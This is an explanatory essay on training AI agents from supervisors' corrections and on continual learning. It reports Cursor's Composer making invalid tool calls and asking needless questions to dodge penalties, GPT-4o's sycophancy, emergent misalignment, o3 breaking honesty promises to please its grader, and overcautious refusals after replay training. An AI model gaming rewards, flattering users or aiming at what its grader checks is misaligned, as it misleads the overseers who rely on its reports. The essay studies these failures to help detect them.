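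In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, developers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. That reduces the oversight burden, although it comes from the model making suggestions less often.

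*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor applied a similar method to its coding agent, Composer, in March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model's weights and tests the result for regressions. It can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison between user groups, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

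Whether an edit survives is a useful signal because a developer can lower the reward by deleting bad code, even without complaining. But this training averages over all users. One developer's objection is a tiny part of a batch, so the agent may well repeat the mistake to the same person the next day. Cursor was exploring versions for particular organisations, which would average over fewer people but still not adapt to each developer.

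Composer also learned to exploit the way Cursor collected feedback. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, the model began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

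Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with in a live product, because real users want their work done and will object. That seems right for a broken tool call, but less convincing for the unnecessary questions, which look like diligence to any one user and became visible only in the overall statistics.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's scheme that uses an even cruder signal. It counts a suggestion as rejected if the user does not accept it within ten seconds, so the model can learn that a good suggestion was bad because the developer took longer than that to read it.

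Of these products, Cursor comes closest to training on a written correction, with a method described in *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026). A session can involve hundreds of tool calls, and a single reward at the end gives little information about which one was wrong. So Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake. If the model called a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the hint lists the available tools. For that turn only, Cursor then trains the model without the hint to match the probabilities it gives with the hint.

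This method does almost exactly what fine-tuning on a correction should do, since it moves P(y | x; θ) towards P(y | x, c; θ). It also confines the change to the step that went wrong. But Cursor writes the hints itself during training and has not published figures for their effect alone, so it is unclear how well the method would work with the hurried and sometimes mistaken remarks of real supervisors.

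### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow set of examples can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. Jan Betley and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant inserted security flaws into code without telling the user. The resulting model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

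Later experiments found the same effect in other models and subjects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers then added a direction associated with honesty to the model's internal activations while it ran. This reduced the rate to 24.2% in one version and 20.8% in another, both still far too high for a product.

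None of these experiments used supervisors' corrections, and ordinary corrections should be much safer, since they replace bad outputs with better ones. Corrections are dangerous when they reward something harmful. A hurried team might repeatedly tell its coding agent to remove access checks that make tests fail, much as the note in *The Memory Trap* led an agent to remove a restriction on confidential files. Each correction would look like a coding preference, but together they would resemble Betley's training data. It is still unknown whether a realistic mixture of good and bad corrections would have the same effect.

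Using a small adapter does not by itself prevent emergent misalignment. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues showed in 2025 that even a rank-1 adapter, an extremely small one, could produce it. The number of training examples may matter more. In Betley's experiments, models trained on 500 different examples were much less misaligned than those trained on 6,000, so training a separate adapter on 24 examples is probably less risky than training on a large pool of corrections.

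Changing the training schedule does not seem to help. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong case in which the model learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned overall. They also found that the model's internal activations before fine-tuning could help predict which test questions it would answer badly afterwards. Developers might use such predictions to decide what to test after each round of training.

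The wording of the examples makes a bigger difference. When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for a security class, the broad misalignment did not appear, although the code was the same. In inoculation prompting, which builds on this idea, developers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model learns it as a response to the instruction and is less likely to show it elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the technique helps only partly and can still have unwanted effects.

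For corrections, this suggests recording the reason along with the replacement. If a supervisor removed an access check because the code runs only in a test environment, the training example should include that fact. Otherwise the example teaches the model to remove access checks.

### Training on approval

The best-known failure of training on user feedback was an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The updated model praised users excessively and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

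Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released several changes together, so its account does not establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone.

A rating is not the same as a correction. A thumbs-down leaves open whether the answer was wrong or merely unwelcome, whereas "look the name up in the directory" can be followed and checked. But a supervisor who corrects the agent every time it disagrees would produce training data with the same bias. (An agent that stores sycophantic notes affects one user's later sessions, while a sycophantic model affects everyone.)

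Nobody has to reward flattery on purpose for it to spread. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with an equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that is visible in an output, the change in its average level over one training step is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

Here, s is 1 if an output shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, ω is the output's probability after the step divided by its probability before, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when they tend to be high together. A trait therefore spreads if it tends to occur in outputs that training makes more likely, whatever the reason.

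Suppose 30% of an agent's answers contain flattery, and supervisors approve 80% of those and 70% of the rest. If one step of training changes each answer's probability in proportion to its approval rate, the share with flattery rises to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 32.9%.

After ten such steps it would be 62%, even though supervisors only slightly preferred flattery at any point.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small model that answered arithmetic questions while a user suggested an answer. The reward depended only on correctness, but the researchers varied how often the user was right, from 10% to 90%. The equation closely tracked how much wrong suggestions influenced the model over the course of training. The setup resembles having a supervisor who is usually right, since agreeing is then a good way to earn approval, but multiple-choice arithmetic is very different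 from reviewing an agent's work.

Developers can use the same reasoning as a defence, because they can measure a trait before training starts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicted the gains in each part of the reward from how common a behaviour already was and how strongly the reward favoured it. Across 318 training runs, predictions of this kind had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. A company could check whether supervisors approve flattering answers more often than plain ones, and adjust the reward before release.

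### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to aim at whatever its grader approves, even when that differs from what its developers or users want. Ordinary tests can't distinguish aiming for the grader's approval from aiming for what those people want, because both lead to identical behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two aims by fine-tuning two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured how differently the copies behaved. They avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise that as a test.

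They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty and breaking it to finish some code.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

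The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also tended to side with the grader more as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied. Training a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe the released product. The documents may also have affected honesty in other ways, since both sets reduced promise-breaking well below its usual rate on the earlier version. The effect may not occur in other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was a course project, and Olmo 3 may have had much less reinforcement learning than o3, so the failed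 replication is better evidence that the effect depends on that training than that the original result was wrong.

Variety in training may be one of the conditions. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards helps in every environment, while a habit that helps in one is useless in the next. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which van der Weij and colleagues published in December, develops a more formal framework for why traits spread during training, intended to let researchers test such arguments with measurements.

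None of these studies trained a model on supervisors' corrections, so applying their findings to corrections is an extrapolation. It is a worrying one because thousands of supervisors want different things, and a model trained on all their corrections could do well by working out what each of them is likely to check. Højmark and colleagues warn that further training may then change only which behavior the model expects to be rewarded in a particular setting. After Nyechiel's correction, such an agent would look names up in meeting briefs because Nyechiel checks them there, so Nyechiel would see the mistake disappear while the agent went on guessing in documents that nobody reads.

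A company could test for this by checking a random sample of the work that supervisors don't normally review. If a correction has taught the agent to look names up, wrong names should become equally rare in that sample and in the briefs. If they become rare only in the briefs, the agent has learned which work its supervisor checks.

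## Models that keep learning while in use

A single round of fine-tuning uses a fixed set of examples, and the company can test the result before anyone relies on it. In continual learning, corrections keep arriving and the weights keep changing while people use the model. The company may have to train Tuesday's update without Monday's corrections, because it deleted them for privacy or could not afford to store everything. If the two sets of corrections affect the same weights, the new update can overwrite what the model learned on Monday. Self-Direction avoids this by giving each lesson its own adapter, but it loads the adapter only after the model has failed.

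The problem also arises outside language models. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations over five years. A model had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the older ones still in use, and the machines produced too much sensor data to keep it all. Continual-learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included ordinary fine-tuning.

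### How one correction overwrites another

A model with three weights is enough to show how this happens. Suppose its chance of looking up a name is the sum of the weights for the features an email has. The possible features are an unfamiliar handle, a missing signature and a signature, and each weight starts at 0.

The supervisor first corrects the model for guessing a name in an unsigned email. Training raises the two relevant weights equally, to 0.5 each, so the chance of a lookup becomes 100%. But the handle's weight also counts in signed emails, so the model now does an unnecessary lookup for half of those. The supervisor corrects this too, and training lowers the weights for the handle and the signature by 0.25 each.

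| | Handle | No signature | Signature | Looks up unsigned | Looks up signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first correction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| After the second, with ordinary training | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 75% | 0% |
| After the second, with replay | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 100% | 0% |
| After the second, with a penalty or a sparse update | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 100% | 0% |

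With ordinary training, the model goes back to guessing in a quarter of unsigned emails, although nobody told it to. Another similar exception, such as one for mailing lists, would halve the handle's weight again and reduce lookups in unsigned emails to 62.5%. The last two rows show that the same three weights can satisfy both corrections, so the corrections never conflicted.

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, so the model has to keep getting the unsigned email right. A penalty makes it costly to change weights that mattered for earlier lessons. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, minimises

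loss on the new examples + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ is its estimated importance to the earlier lesson, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The signature's weight had no role in the first lesson, so its F is zero and training can change it freely. A sparse update gets the same result by changing only that weight.

Large models have no such neat division, because most of their weights contribute to many tasks. As a result, they can lose so much earlier learning that researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained a small Qwen3 model on mathematics and then on medical questions. The medical training lowered its mathematics score by 32.5 percentage points.

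### Sparse memory

The most encouraging result for corrections that supply a fact comes from Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They used a model with 1.3 billion weights in which a memory of one million slots replaces part of one layer. The model consults only a few slots for each token. To find the slots specific to a new fact, the researchers score each one as

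share of lookups in the new text × log( (N + 1) / (n + 1) ),

where N is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison and n is the number of those batches that used the slot. With N = 1,000, a slot that receives 1% of the lookups and appears in 9 ordinary batches scores 0.046. A slot that receives 2% but appears in every batch scores 0, so training leaves it alone. In the main test, each update changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots.

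Lin and colleagues taught a model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and then tested it on other general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with an adapter, but by only 11% with sparse updates, which taught it the new facts equally well. Each training batch consisted of paraphrases of a single fact, so one sentence from a supervisor might be enough to train in a correction.

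But the tests covered only factual questions, and the model had its memory from the start of training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already-trained models and also reports little forgetting. Neither result shows that a sparse update could teach a model a way of working, which may involve far more of the network than a fact does.

### Fast and slow weights

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a network whose parts update at different speeds. The fast parts adapt quickly to new text but soon overwrite what they learned, while the slow parts change rarely and keep knowledge longer. If a fast part loses something, the network can recover some of it from a slower one.

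A model called Hope was more accurate than the methods it was compared with on three tests that required learning new categories of text over time. One of those methods simply kept examples in the context window.

Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was not new and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". He added that when several learning systems run in parallel, it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake. That would be a serious problem for a supervisor trying to find out why a correction failed. Behrouz himself doubted that the method was enough to solve continual learning. The Hope models had at most 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than a commercial assistant, and the tests did not show whether they could learn new skills in real work.

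### A model that teaches itself

Self-distillation relies on the fact that models often perform well when the right guidance is in the context window. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the task and an expert's demonstration, while the student receives only the task. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's, much as Cursor's training with hints does.

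On a test of choosing the right software tool, the original model solved 42% of the tasks alone and all of them when given a demonstration. The model with a demonstration is therefore a good teacher, and its behavior stays fairly close to the original model's, which should limit forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn, it kept its earlier skills as it learned the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined once training moved on to another.

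The method needs about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and takes four times as long. It did not eliminate forgetting, and it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a model of 3 billion weights, which was too weak a teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues used expert demonstrations. They did not test noisy demonstrations or user conversations, such as a supervisor's hurried remarks, and leave these to future work.

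A related method did much worse over a longer sequence. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested self-distillation policy optimization, in which the teacher can see feedback rather than only a demonstration. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. Its score on a hard mathematics test rose from 32.7% to 56.4% after the mathematics stage but fell to 34.4% by the end. Its tool-use score fell from 48.9% before training to 9.9% at the end. In a version whose teacher changed quickly, the model's scores dropped to near zero after the third stage.

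Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers, taught the model less at first but left it better than the original in every area. Wang and colleagues suggest that self-distillation trains on every token, so it also reinforces the teacher's quirks, which then pass into the next teacher. The second study shows that a method can look excellent after one lesson and fail after four. It does not refute the first study, because the two used different methods and training data.

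Cursor's coding agent, Composer, is the clearest deployed example of repeated updates and can get new weights every five hours. Cursor trains Composer on real sessions because the company considers the person overseeing an agent much harder to simulate than the computer the agent works on.

### How harmless updates weaken refusals

An update can also overwrite safety training. By 2023, researchers had shown that fine-tuning a model on harmless data could make it more willing to answer dangerous requests. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat this as another case of catastrophic forgetting, in which the model forgets its earlier training to refuse. They trained Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on mathematics, film reviews or code. The table shows how many harmful requests the model answered afterwards.

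| Training method | After mathematics | After film reviews | After code | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
| Replay of refusals | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| Staying close to the old model's internal state | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% |
| Penalty on important weights | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% |
| Merging old and new weights | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 22.8% |

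Dark experience replay, the replay method in the table, stores a few refusals along with the scores from which the safe model computed its token probabilities. Training then keeps the new model's scores close to the stored ones. For the mathematics task, 250 stored examples were enough alongside 5,000 new ones.

Replay also worked when the new data contained harmful examples, which matters if some corrections are bad. With 20% harmful data, the model trained with replay answered 3.5% of harmful requests. The rate reached 55.6% with the method that stays close to the old model's internal state. But replay made the model overcautious. With 10% harmful data, it refused 14.4% of requests that only looked dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. A supervisor would have to deal with those refusals as a new type of error.

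Llama 2 dates from 2023, and each of these models received only one update after its safety training. Bach and colleagues tested newer models on four updates in a row, covering general instructions, mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension. Before these updates, Qwen2.5 complied with about 2% of harmful requests. Averaged over the four stages, its rate was 36.7% with ordinary training and 17.4% with a penalty on important weights. For Llama 3.1, the penalty reduced the rate only from 44.2% to 40.2%, and on a second set of harmful requests the rate was slightly higher with the penalty.

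The paper's own method selects training examples by how strongly each one would change the weights. It keeps the fifth of the examples whose effect is closest to the middle and discards those with the strongest effect. This lowered the average rate to 10.2% for Qwen2.5 and 18.3% for Llama 3.1, with little or no loss in task performance. The method needs no stored refusals, but it added 51% to the computation.

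This method could be a poor fit for corrections. An example tends to have a strong effect when the model's usual answer is far from the desired one, which is also when a supervisor is most likely to object. A filter that discards such examples might protect refusals by discarding the most important corrections. Bach and colleagues did not test whether this happens. Replay looks safer for a company that can keep a stock of refusals.

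### Testing a model that keeps changing

A safety test applies only to the weights that the company tested, and every update changes them. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid once a model keeps learning after release, according to Transformer. The company therefore needs to know how much the current model differs from the approved one.

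*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) describes a method for measuring changes in a model's dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as accepting correction or turning down unnecessary power. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest and 30 about accepting oversight, each in six wordings, and added 35 harmful requests from an existing test. Another model classified the answers as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the share of aligned answers.

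To check the measurement, Kaplan first collected two sets of answers from an unchanged model. The sets should differ only by chance, and they did. On self-interest, the difference was statistically significant for 2 of 40 model versions, which is what a 5% error rate predicts.

He then produced drift of known strength by fine-tuning models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varying the share that was subtly harmful. He gave a comparison model the same amount of training on correct answers only, which separates the effect of harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. The table shows the change in aligned answers about self-interest, in percentage points, for Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers.

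| Harmful share of the training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers would have passed with reasoning on, but the same weights gave far fewer aligned answers with reasoning off. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a company has to test every setting its customers use. The cause of the difference remains uncertain. Kaplan found little sign that the model was forming bad intentions in its reasoning and then hiding them. One possibility is that the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers without it.

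An overall score can also hide drift. In a smaller preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven dispositions with reasoning on. The share of aligned answers fell by 2.6 points across all seven, which was within the noise, but by about 18 points on self-interest. When he repeated the self-interest test with new questions, the drop was 12 points, so the change was real but the first figure was probably too high.

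Training only on good medical advice also made the models refuse fewer harmful requests. Compared with the original models, the refusal rate fell by 19 percentage points for Llama 3.1 and by 31 points for Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons in advance, but they agree with the findings on refusals above.

The study used two small models and deliberate contamination, so it does not show how much drift ordinary corrections cause. Its questions are also recognisable as tests, so a model that behaved well only when tested could pass.

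### Small changes that add up

With 30 questions, the smallest drift in self-interest that Kaplan could reliably detect was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. Suppose each update makes a model 1 point worse and the test reliably detects a change of 8 points. Comparing each version with the previous one would usually miss the decline, however long it went on, but comparing each version with the approved one should reveal it after about eight updates, or 40 hours if the model updates every five hours.

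Detecting a 1-point change directly would take 1,920 questions, 64 times as many as detecting an 8-point change, because halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. With six wordings of each question and two answers to each wording, each version of the model would have to produce 23,040 answers. A computer can handle that, but somebody would have to write and review the questions.

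Frequent tests also produce false alarms. A model updated every five hours is updated about 1,750 times a year. If it is tested after each update, and an unchanged model fails one test in 20 by chance, there would be about 88 false alarms a year for each disposition tested. Repeating a failed test before calling in a person would remove most of them.

### One customer's copy or everyone's

Retesting adds to supervisors' work even if software runs the tests, because people have to check unclear results and decide whether to release the update. If this takes two hours per version, a company that updates one shared model every week spends two hours a week on it. If each of 20 customers has a separate copy, the company spends 40 hours a week, a full-time job. With updates every five hours, it would spend about 67 hours a week on the shared model or 1,344 on the separate copies.

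In the earlier example, each type of error takes up 3.2 minutes per session. After 38 sessions, an update that permanently removes one type has therefore saved more time than its two-hour retest took. Twenty supervisors sharing the model would reach 38 sessions after about two each, while a supervisor with a separate copy would need to complete all 38.

But a shared update also spreads mistakes. If it introduces a new error of the same size, the 20 supervisors lose a total of 64 minutes in one round of sessions instead of 3.2. A correction that suits one customer can also be wrong for another who wants the opposite. All 20 supervisors may have to relearn where the model tends to fail, as the users in Bansal's experiment did.

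A company can reduce these risks by releasing each shared update to a small group first and keeping the approved weights so it can restore them. Separate copies limit the damage from a bad update, but each copy has fewer people who might notice the problem. A correction that concerns only one customer, such as one about who owns an email handle, rarely justifies a separate set of weights when a note would do.

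### Legal rules for planned changes

Regulators have faced the same problem with products that need approval before sale. The European Union and the United States both let providers describe future changes in advance so that not every update needs a new approval.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a conformity assessment before a provider sells a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into what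 the system learns from.

Under the original timetable, these rules would apply to uses such as hiring from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to as late as December 2027 and the second to as late as August 2028.

A 2022 US law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The FDA issued its final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. A plan includes a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For instance, the maker of software that detects strokes might plan to retrain it on images from a new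 scanner and specify the accuracy the retrained version must reach before release.

Under the guidance, the manufacturer should also state whether updates will happen automatically or by hand, and whether they will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals. The second question is the choice between a shared model and separate copies, and the manufacturer has to explain how it will test whichever it chooses.

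Most coding and email assistants are neither high-risk systems under the AI Act nor medical devices, so these rules would not cover Nyechiel's agent. A company could still write a similar plan for itself, with limits on what the agent may learn, tests for each update and conditions for undoing one. Setting those limits would be difficult because supervisors can correct almost anything, while the FDA recommends limiting a plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. Learning new names from the company directory would fit that description, but learning from whatever supervisors say would be too broad.
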